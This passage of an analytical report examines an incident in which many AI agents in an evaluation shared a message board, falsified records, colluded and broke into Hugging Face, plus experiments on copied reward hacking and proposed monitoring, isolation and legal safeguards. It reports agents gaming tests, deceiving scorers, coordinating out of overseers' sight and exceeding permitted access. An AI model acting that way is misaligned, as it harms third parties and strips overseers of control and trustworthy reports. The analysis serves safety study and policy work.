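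The researchers conclude that peers mattered only for models that were still deciding. That fits Sol, whose agents submitted as soon as their tests passed and never opened the peer's message. It does not fit Gemini, because almost every Gemini agent cheated regardless of what the message said, even though nearly all of them read it and hardly any had cheated when the peer posted it.

The wording of the task may explain some of the high rates. The instructions said the task would be accepted when all tests passed, and they forbade changing the test file but not writing the expected answer into the code. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, the instructions forbade both, but 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading a similar sentence about acceptance. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated in teams with an empty record. Neither group had seen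 a peer cheat.

#### Method, permission and company

A peer's accepted cheat shows an agent a method, suggests that the method is allowed, and lets the agent know it would not be the only one cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* comes closest to separating these influences. All 84 agents copied a cheat when the record presented it as a teammate's accepted work, and 72 of 84 copied the identical cheat when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt. Having a peer as the source added 14 percentage points, so most of the copying did not depend on the cheat coming from a peer.

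Permission mattered more. Telling agents in one added line that an audit had reversed the acceptance of the teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate cut copying from 96 to 68 per cent. Agents often gave the acceptance as their reason for copying. The paper also used a probe, a simple detector trained on a model's internal activity, to look for signs of permission in the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On a scale where 0 meant working alone and 1 meant being told that cheating was allowed, an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support.

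Even so, 68 per cent of agents copied a cheat that they knew had earned a penalty. Permission can hardly explain that, but the cheat also showed agents how to pass a test that no honest solution could pass, which could explain it. Seeing a working method did not always have much effect, though. When agents working alone saw a working cheat with no named author, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 of 60, and naming an accepted teammate as the author made no difference. Part of the reason may be that agents copied cheats written by other agents much more often than those written by the experimenter.

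#### How much to attribute to peers

One way to express the peers' share is to ask what fraction of violations would not have happened without them:

share due to peers = (rate with peers – rate without) ÷ rate with peers

For a cheating teammate in the coding chat, this gives 5 per cent across all models and 20 per cent for DeepSeek. For one accepted cheat in the shared record, it gives 54 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 90 per cent for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either set of experiments, so it had no cheating to attribute to peers. How much rule-breaking peers cause depends on the model, the instructions, and how many agents would have broken the rule anyway.

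The shares also need not add up to 100 per cent, because when a violation needs two causes, removing either one prevents it. If the faulty test had been correct, none of these agents would have needed to cheat, so the faulty test caused all of the cheating too.

### The July case

Shared causes, rather than peer influence, may explain some of the violations. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and most of the tasks they discussed were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Copies that independently came up with message boards, mailboxes and, it seems, ways to falsify records could also come to the same decision about a forbidden target.

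The timing also supports this, since most agents joined only after the attack began to produce results. Many had already been trying to deceive the scorer, so the attack only gave them a new way to do it.

The main evidence for peer influence is that so few agents made the discoveries. One agent found the credentials, which it posted for everyone, and also worked out how to extract private data. Without the board, each of the other agents would have had to find its own way in, within its own budget, and probably few would have thought of Hugging Face. METR's account describes far fewer than hundreds of separate discoveries. Agents also left other projects to join, some on assignment, and their hope of learning about the scorer depended on a belief that was repeatedly posted on the board.

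Peers probably account for most of the attack's scale, because they supplied the method and the target. The agents' willingness to attack seems to have come largely from the model's training and from tasks that left them with nothing legitimate to try. It is unknown how much seeing hundreds of others take part added to that willingness. The coding experiments suggest that it could have added a lot for undecided agents, but the agents in those experiments made at most about 20 moves each, and their cheating harmed no outside company.

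OpenAI could learn more from records it already holds. Several agents often had the same task, and most agents in the evaluations never used the board. OpenAI could therefore compare copies that had the same task and a similar budget, some on the board and some not. This would rule out many of the shared causes but not all, because an agent that searched widely enough to find the board may also have been more inclined to attack.

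### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would give copies of one model the same task in a sealed simulation and decide at random what their message board shows. The simulation would include a realistic outside service that the instructions put out of bounds. Four versions of the board would be enough to begin with:

| Version | A usable method | Peers who say they broke the rule |
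|---|---|---|
| Ordinary technical posts | No | No |
| An anonymous technical note | Yes | No |
| Reports from peers, without details | No | Yes |
| Reports from peers, with the method | Yes | Yes |

Researchers would count attempts to enter the service as well as successes, since an agent without a method may try and fail. Suppose 10 per cent of agents try with the ordinary board, 30 per cent when the note describing the method is added, 20 per cent when the peers' reports are added, and 60 per cent when both are added. The note alone would raise the rate by 20 percentage points and the reports alone by 10. Together they would raise it by 50, which is 20 more than the sum of their separate effects.

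Half of the agents in each group would get a task they can solve, and half would get one they cannot. If the July attack was mainly a response to hopeless tasks, whether an agent can solve its task should affect rule-breaking more than anything on the board does. Repeating the experiment with a second model would show how far the results depend on traits the agents share. Researchers could estimate thresholds by varying the number of peers who report breaking the rule, from one to several hundred.

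The first experiments should give each agent a frozen copy of its board, so that no agent can affect another. About 290 agents per version would then give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 20 to 30 per cent. Live boards would show how violations build on one another, but agents on the same board would no longer be independent. Researchers would therefore have to assign whole boards to versions at random. With 50 agents on each board and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the same comparison would need about 35 boards (1,750 agents) per version.

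An experiment of that size is expensive if agents run for days, as many did in July, and short runs would leave out the long contact that may have made peers persuasive. The best subject would be IM1 itself, but OpenAI has cut off access to it. Testing a different model could show how peer influence works in general, but not how much of it there was on that board.

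## Safeguards for agents that communicate

The July attack depended on several conditions at once, including a place to exchange messages, tasks that agents could not solve honestly, and agents that took orders from strangers. Removing any one of these conditions might have prevented the attack or kept it small, so developers can act without knowing exactly how much of the rule-breaking was due to peer influence.

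The parts of a system that a developer can change depend on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), guidance the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguishes three settings. If one organisation runs every agent, as OpenAI did in July, it can change any part of the system. If several organisations share a system under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there is no common authority, so each organisation has to verify or contain whatever other agents send.

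### Closing the channel

Two agents can communicate through any shared service where one agent's actions change what the other sees. To stop agents from communicating, a developer has to give each one its own storage and a read-only copy of the software it needs, and hide every trace of other agents' requests. OpenAI withdrew the shared login before the July attack, but that was not enough to stop the agents from communicating.

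On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and it later removed the package server from its research sandboxes. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. Some agents may still use a service that provides stored copies of web pages. The July board was in a store of cached files, so if agents share these copies, the service needs the same isolation.

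Communication between agents weakens layered defences like these. Suppose an agent has to get past two barriers and has a 1 per cent chance of passing each. If 1,200 agents try independently, the chance that at least one passes both is

1 – (1 – 0.01 × 0.01)¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 11 per cent

If the agents share a board, the first to get past the first barrier can tell the others how. All 1,200 then face only the second barrier, and at least one is almost certain to get through. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that a channel can be dangerous even if no agent persuades another to do anything it wouldn't have done alone.

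Closing one channel may not stop agents from communicating through others. METR found that the July agents also communicated through other parts of the package server and through outside services. These carried a small minority of the messages, but agents could have moved to them if OpenAI had closed the main board. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing experiment kept their prices aligned through a public list after losing their private channel.

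Isolation also has a drawback, because agents often do better work together. Anthropic reports that in the search for security flaws described earlier, the team found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, though it used more tokens and searched more widely. Only 12 flaws were found by both, and the independent agents found nine that the team missed, so a developer may want to use both methods.

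A developer can keep some of the benefits of communication by giving agents that share a task an official channel and reading what they write there. The agents may still use other channels, since training with an official one may have taught OpenAI's models to improvise others. Where a task allows it, Reid and colleagues recommend avoiding the problem by using a fixed sequence of model calls instead of autonomous agents.

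### Letting an agent stop

An agent with an unsolvable task has less reason to look for outside help if it can earn a reward for reporting that the task is unsolvable. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that check how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders reward the agent for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely.

One of OpenAI's training tasks told an agent to publish a post on a local social media site and make the post's "updated" time show a particular value, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had far more privileges than it needed and used them to change the time, and OpenAI's training rewarded it. With the new graders, the agent should score higher if it reports that the site cannot set the time.

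The size of the reward for stopping involves a trade-off. Suppose a solved task earns 1 point and stopping earns *s*. If *p* is the agent's chance of solving the task honestly and *c* is the chance that the grader accepts a cheat, then

- stopping pays better than an honest attempt when *s* > *p*
- stopping pays better than cheating when *s* > *c*

If the reward for stopping, *s*, is 0.3, the agent gains by giving up on a task that it had a 25 per cent chance of solving. But it gains more by cheating if the grader accepts 40 per cent of cheats (*c* = 0.4). Raising *s* would discourage cheating, but it would also encourage agents to quit hard tasks early. Making the grader better at catching cheats lowers *c* without encouraging agents to quit.

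A developer could also reward an agent for stopping only when the task really is broken, but it's hard to know which tasks are. Even a correct answer doesn't show that a task is sound. ExploitGym's creators estimate that at least 270 of its tasks have no intended solution, yet OpenAI's models had produced correct answers to all but 198 tasks. If the estimate is right, the models answered at least 72 of those tasks by some other route. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task is solvable.

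Stricter grading may also teach agents to hide their cheating. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that as long as bad behaviour tends to earn a high reward, adding another model as a grader puts pressure on agents to misbehave less visibly. A fall in detected cheating during training could therefore mean that agents cheat less or that they hide it better. To find out which, a developer needs some checks that are not used in training.

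### Identity and authority

A digital signature proves who wrote a message, but not that the author has the authority to approve the requested action. Similarly, a bank may recognise a clerk's signature on a loan approval and still reject the approval because the clerk has no power to approve loans.

Signed messages on the July board established only which agent had sent them. Checking authority also requires a record of who is responsible for each agent and what that person or organisation has allowed it to do. Reid and colleagues recommend giving every running copy its own persistent identity, because a record that names only the model cannot distinguish one copy from another.

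They also recommend limiting what an agent can pass on when it delegates work:

permissions of the receiving agent ⊆ permissions of the sending agent

The symbol ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. An agent with permission to attack one practice program could ask a helper to attack the same program, but could not give it permission to attack Hugging Face. A long chain of agents could not give that permission either, because none of them had it to begin with. OpenAI could not have granted it, because the servers belonged to Hugging Face.

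Reid and colleagues warn that agents tend to assume somebody has already approved the requests they receive. An agent with broad permissions may then use them on behalf of an agent with few, which security specialists call the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to check each request against what the responsible person allowed, even if earlier agents accepted it. Organisations often require one person to propose an important action and another to approve it. The July agents nominally followed this rule when one waited for another's "GO", but a second agent's approval gives little protection if that agent also lacks authority and wants the same forbidden result.

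Developers can make these checks easier by having agents send requests as forms with fixed fields. Reid and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant that asks a booking agent, in ordinary prose, for a flight to Sydney. The booking agent guesses the missing details and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent sees that the departure airport is blank and asks for it. A field for the person who authorised an action could work the same way, provided a program checked the entry against the operator's records. But agents would not have to fill in the form on a board they had built themselves.

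#### Teaching agents whom to distrust

OpenAI is building training environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and others in which agents must keep to their original task and permissions after they discover exposed credentials or meet persuasive peers. An agent that had learned this well would not have let a stranger's "GO" override its own conclusion that Hugging Face was out of bounds. OpenAI announced the environments in August 2026 without publishing results from them.

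Current models vary in how well they recognise an unreliable peer. Anthropic tested this by having a model make decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the model that any scout might be unreliable, but it could detect the lies by comparing overlapping reports. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent. The experiment tested only lies about facts, so it doesn't show whether the same models would reject an order from an agent without the authority to give it.

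Teaching agents to distrust one another more may create other problems. Groups in another Anthropic experiment often chose the wrong option because they gave too little weight to a fact that only one member knew, and more suspicion could make this worse. Anderson describes a more serious side effect. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business contest. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when it left out both for Opus 4.8. It is therefore unclear how much the resistance training contributed, but the case is a good reason to test agents for aggression as well as gullibility.

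#### Instructions and checks around the model

A developer can also restrain an agent through its harness, without retraining the model. The harness in OpenAI's customer products includes standing instructions to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. After the incident, OpenAI created a test of whether a model will compromise infrastructure. It reports that a model's tendency to do so on this test "can drop over 100x" with the production harness and instructions.

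The figure is promising, but OpenAI gives few details and omits the underlying rates. Its use of the word "can" also suggests that the reduction was not always so large. Its technical report describes the experiments as preliminary and compares the production setup with the lighter, generic instructions OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. The report attributes the improvement to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another.

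Making each agent a hundred times less likely to break a rule may not make the group a hundred times safer. Suppose 120 of 1,200 agents would break into an outside system. If better instructions cut that number a hundredfold, about one would remain, and it could still post what it found for the rest. The instructions would still help, because they would also make the other agents less likely to use the post, but a test would have to include a message board to show by how much.

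OpenAI also has a feature called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and either blocks them or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI ran it on a set of transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This doesn't show that auto-review would have stopped the attack, because an agent in a live run might respond to a blocked action by trying something else. The July agents also had no user who could confirm actions.

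Some of these protections would interfere with the test. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work because it wanted to measure what its models could do, and those classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work. Instructions to leave other companies' systems alone seem less likely to interfere, since the tasks never required agents to enter those systems.

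Permissions can also become outdated during a long run. Daniel Alabi, an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, argues that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although an agent can create new risks as it gains new abilities (reported in Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Each such change should prompt a review of what the agent can do, which tools it may use, and whether it should continue. In July, internet access and working credentials would both have counted as such changes. An agent that learns quickly could trigger many reviews, so a developer would have to decide which changes are important enough to require one.

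### Watching and pausing the group

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of agents' chains of thought whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. OpenAI says that if its current monitors had been running in July, they would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

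That estimate comes from OpenAI's own review, for which it used its knowledge of the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the monitors would catch a repeat of the incident than that they would catch unfamiliar behaviour. OpenAI cautions that future incidents may look different.

Monitoring each agent separately can also miss harm that shows only in the group's combined work. Anderson cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which hackers used several Claude agents whose individual jobs looked harmless. He argues more generally that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each member seems safe when tested alone.

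A monitor for the whole group could combine records from many agents and look for patterns that would be unusual in independent work. The July agents showed several of these patterns. Agents with unrelated tasks wrote to one another, dozens falsified their records using the same method, and hundreds abandoned their tasks to pursue the same outside target. OpenAI is developing a list of warning signs that staff must escalate, which will include unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs.

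No person could read that many transcripts, so the monitor has to be another model. Anderson recommends choosing one from a different family, because copies of the same model may fail together. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol supports this advice, because the model tended to side with the agents it was reading about. But using a different model only partly solves the problem. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

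#### From an alarm to a pause

The alert of 27 June did not lead staff to stop the run. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

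The two periods add up to an hour. That might have been just short enough in July, when about 80 minutes passed between the first extraction of private data from Hugging Face and the steep rise in participation. Pausing only the agent responsible would have achieved little once another agent had posted the method, so staff would have had to pause every agent that could read the board.

Finding every running agent that needs to be shut down can be difficult. After OpenAI identified the cause of the incident, it blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving IM1 and related models. It then found another version of the model still running and shut that down on 29 July. OpenAI is building tools to stop evaluations across the company by type of agent, task or workload, which should help if its records of what is running are complete.

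Pausing whole groups makes false alarms more disruptive. If a monitor wrongly raised a severe alarm for one agent in 10,000, an evaluation with 20,000 agents would produce two false alarms on average, and each could interrupt all the other agents. OpenAI acknowledges that its response to the incident has required substantial engineering work and delayed its research.

Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that an operator can return agents to an earlier state. The checkpoints would also have to include the shared storage, because resetting only the agents would leave their messages on the board.

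#### Slowing the spread

A developer can make false or unapproved material less convincing by labelling it. In AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked an agent running Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it was not real. Reid and colleagues suggest that a label showing who made the file, and on what evidence, would have distinguished it from a genuine file. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

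Labels could also show that an operator has rejected a method. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, such a notice made agents less likely to copy a cheat, though most still did.

When agents have to reach a decision together, Reid and colleagues recommend having each one answer before it sees the others' answers. This should reduce conformity because there is no majority to follow yet. They also suggest adding an agent that disagrees on purpose, which is riskier because dissenters had mixed effects in the conformity experiments.

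### A way to reach a human

The July agents had no obvious way to tell a human about the attack. A developer could provide a reporting tool and describe it in every agent's standing instructions. Reports would need to go to someone who can pause a run, through a channel separate from those the agents use to talk to one another. Sending a report should not end the agent's run or lower its score, because that would penalize the agent for being honest.

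The evidence for such a tool is indirect. In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting instructions, many agents asked for a human to intervene once they understood the problem, so some models will ask for help when they see a reason to. But the tool may do little unless training rewards its use. OpenAI plans to reward agents for asking for clarification, which is similar, but an agent could learn to ask about its own task without learning to report what its peers are doing.

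Rewarding reports is difficult for the same reason as rewarding agents for stopping. Agents will report things that don't matter if the reward is too large, but may report nothing without one. Developers could require each report to point to specific messages or actions, so that a monitor can check it and combine duplicates. Otherwise, a board like the one in July could produce hundreds of reports about the same event.

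Staff would also have to treat agents' reports as seriously as other warnings. OpenAI's planned response procedure will define which teams must respond to misbehaviour by models and who decides whether to pause or restart the work. The procedure covers concerns raised by automated monitors and employees, but does not mention reports from agents.

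## Rules, investigation and responsibility

Permissions and safety tests usually apply to one agent or one model at a time, so they work poorly for groups. In July, an agent needed only its permission to install software to start the message board. Much of what followed was small contributions, such as answering a question or posting part of a file.

An essay in Tech Policy Press describes a similar gap for single agents. Designers set permissions for individual operations, such as which commands an agent can run, but the harm depends on the operations' combined effect. The essay argues that no major governance framework connects the two levels. When many agents divide up the operations, a reviewer who reads one agent's permissions or transcript may see only a fraction of the damage.

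*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In July, agents cooperated in ways their operator did not want, which is collusion in this sense. The paper also warns that a group can have abilities or goals that none of its members has alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a broader problem, an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in pre-release tests and how they behave in use.

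OpenAI never planned to release IM1, the main model in the July attack, so a test at release would have missed it. In a June progress report, METR (2026) argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at release. A company-wide assessment could also cover what agents share, such as a package server.

### What the reporting laws cover

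California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent.

Most of the law's categories depend on severe harm. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

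Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators at a hearing on 10 August that the July attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the breakouts triggered the law.

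One category fits the July case better, because it doesn't require an injury. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* summarises it as "deliberate evasion of safeguards". Under the statute, it applies only when a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

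In July, agents falsified parts of their own records, which OpenAI had not designed the test to elicit. But they did so mainly to fool an automated scorer, and the text doesn't make clear whether a scorer counts as part of a developer's controls. It is also debatable whether small trial falsifications show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published their reports, so the state may not have known about the falsified records when it reached its view.

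The message board alone would almost certainly not have counted under SB 53, which has no category for unauthorised communication between agents, however many take part.

The law does cover problems inside a company. An incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The largest developers must also send the state periodic summaries of "any assessments" they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer that has only assessed its agents one at a time may therefore have nothing to report about groups.

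Other developers would learn little from the reports. The public cannot obtain them through records requests (CalMatters, 2025). The state can share them with legislators and the governor, and may first remove what companies call trade secrets. Starting in 2027, it will also publish its own report on incidents.

Enforcement is also hard to observe. In February, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with an earlier model. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm whether an investigation existed. A month after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen the law.

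#### Europe and New York

The EU AI Act covers more kinds of harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce the risks of both developing and selling them. They must also report serious incidents, including serious harm to property even when nobody is injured.

However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. IM1 may fall under this exception. If it does, and if GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, OpenAI's duty to report might depend on the 5 per cent of attacking agents that were copies of Sol. That would be odd, since both kinds of agent used the same board and took part in the same attack.

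The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, comes closer to naming the problem because it lists collusion with other AI systems among the tendencies developers should consider when they look for serious risks. It gives them five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, a category that includes cyberattacks. The attack on Hugging Face could plausibly qualify. If agents merely wrote to one another, the developer would be expected to assess it, but probably not to report it.

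New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report. The final version follows California's law closely. If New York's officials read it as narrowly as California's read theirs, no report would be due in a case like this one, so the shorter deadline would make no difference.

#### Reporting before there is harm

A law could instead require developers to report some kinds of unsanctioned coordination before anyone is harmed, as airlines report near misses. OpenAI staff recognised the first message board on 27 June. If that had started the clock, the deadlines would have fallen on these dates:

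| Time allowed | Report due | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 30 June | Agents were still using the first board |
| 5 days | 2 July | The server failed two days later |
| 15 days | 12 July | The attack on Hugging Face was a day old |

A legal duty to file a report with the state would probably have brought the board to the attention of senior staff, although the report by itself would not have stopped the agents. The leaders who restarted the evaluations on 7 July did not know the board existed.

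Deciding what to report is difficult. If every note that one agent left for another counted, regulators would receive thousands of trivial reports. A narrower rule might require a report only when agents that a developer meant to isolate tell one another how to get around a restriction. OpenAI's agents had met that condition by 26 May, when they reached the internet partly by using information from the first board.

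### Outside investigation

A report may establish what happened without explaining why, and the right fix depends on why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a simple text filter used to fix a model's bad behaviour. The filter may be enough if the model misbehaved for a harmless reason, such as confusion. If the model intended to get around its developer's controls, it will get around the filter too, and the developer needs stronger and more expensive measures. Somebody has to investigate because the same action can have either cause.

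On 28 July, a month before it published its findings on the attack, METR set out how outside researchers could investigate such incidents. It wants developers to log cases in which agents violate the developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes questions about the behaviour, including whether copies of a model colluded, deceived people, or would have gone further in other circumstances. It also describes questions about the causes, such as whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address those causes.

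METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggested that a narrower one could come first. It carried out the narrower kind at OpenAI.

| What METR proposed | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | Sol, but not IM1 |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Staff answered its questions |
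| Searches of training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed scope |
| Tests of whether agents would have gone further | Not among the seven agreed questions |
| Review of the developer's planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |

Three of the seven questions were about basic information on the models, their instructions and the benchmark. The other four were about the order of events, the agents' collaboration and reasoning, and whether the agents hid what they did. METR could therefore describe how the group worked, but not how the model came to behave that way or whether OpenAI's remedies would help.

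#### The objection to the terms

The main objection is that OpenAI had too much control over an investigation into its own failure, because it chose the dates and had the right to redact. METR's private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed fewer than a third as many in the public version. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and METR made some changes in response. METR needs developers' goodwill for future access, which gives it a reason to soften its criticism.

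OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt the agents received, and OpenAI did not answer a question about the omission (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

METR replies that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. It values having been able to start while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they reported gaps in the data. A company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to invite them back.

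METR corrected OpenAI's early account of the agents' motive, so the terms did not prevent findings that differed from the company's. But the extra visits show how much METR relied on OpenAI's cooperation. A developer with more to hide could accept the same terms, refuse the second visit, and still describe the result as independent. The precedent would be more useful if later investigators could run the models and choose their own questions.

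A METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents. METR reported on 22 October that the pair had found several new vulnerabilities. Their work covers part of what the August investigation left out, since monitoring is one of OpenAI's main remedies. In October and November, METR also published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report.

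Developers have a legitimate security reason to limit what outsiders can take away. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Security can justify keeping material on a developer's premises or out of a public report, but it is a weaker reason for stopping outsiders from investigating a question at all.

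#### An investigator with legal powers

Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena, who want Congress to create a federal body that can compel developers to provide documents and testimony. The body could also work with groups such as METR. Arnold and Llerena would model it on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records for the board, which can also talk to employees and hire outside experts.

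Such a body could have asked how training produced the behaviour without OpenAI's permission. It might also have required OpenAI to keep IM1 available for tests under secure conditions. OpenAI encrypted the model after the attack, so it may still exist.

An order to keep files would not be enough to preserve AI agents' records, because the agents may alter them. In October, METR argued that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most critical security systems.

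The NTSB also keeps learning from accidents separate from assigning blame. US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid. An investigator of AI incidents might need a similar rule, especially if Congress makes developers liable for what their agents do.

### Voluntary commitments and proposals in Congress

At the end of September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed it at a Senate hearing the next day, arguing that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). An auditor could still usefully check, for example, whether agents can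 reach one another through shared services, but a company could ignore the findings without a legal penalty.

Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged in September to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. An evaluator present in June could have asked why a run continued after staff had found agents using a message board, but only if the evaluator could see security alerts as well as test results and had someone to tell.

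Another option is to require a safety case before a large training run. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. For a group of agents, it would have to show that their sandboxes are isolated, that the training does not reward improvised channels, and that staff can stop every agent at once. A safety case that covers only one agent in one sandbox could be correct and still omit the risks from agents influencing each other.

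Some lawmakers want companies to make such commitments together. In September, Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois called on the leading developers to form a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Cooperation would help when agents from different companies meet, as the Sol and Mythos 5 agents did on GitHub. But Senator Josh Hawley opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together more closely, and he does not want them writing their own rules.

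Members of Congress have proposed several stronger powers:

- Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could suspend a model's development after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk" (CFO Dive describes the bill).
- The Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.
- A bipartisan House bill would require security audits by auditors that the Commerce Department accredits.

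The power to halt a model would have helped little during the July attack, because OpenAI did not know that its own agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had locked them out. Audits might have helped earlier by finding that the package server let agents see one another's activity.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI safety legislation before the November election. Senator Maggie Hassan has since planned hearings for the new Congress, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. A government test in which chatbots helped plan terrorist attacks prompted the hearings, so they may focus more on misuse by people than on groups of agents.

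### Who should be responsible

Hawley opened a Senate investigation of OpenAI in September and gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. He called it reckless that testing continued after OpenAI had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). He also says OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear before the Senate. At the hearing on 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, asked companies and the government to publish more about incidents and about how well safeguards work. Several senators supported him, but the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

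Hawley plans a bill that would make companies liable for designing agents recklessly and users liable for deploying them recklessly, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. Prosecutors could also charge a company that knows its agents can commit crimes and fails to create reasonable safeguards.

RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares this to making car manufacturers pay when a robber escapes in one of their cars. It argues that the person who commits a crime should be responsible, and that heavy liability would slow the United States in its competition with China. The comparison works for hackers who misuse an AI tool, but not for the July attack, in which no outsider directed the agents and the company that built them was also running them.

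Calling the agents "rogue" can also hide decisions that people made. One researcher, Mitchell, told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." OpenAI's staff chose the benchmark, the limits on reasoning, the shared server and the lack of live monitoring. But the agents were supposed to hack practice targets, and they chose Hugging Face themselves. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, stresses in the same article that agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. A company can be responsible both for that tendency in its model and for its decisions about the test.

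#### A company's own test

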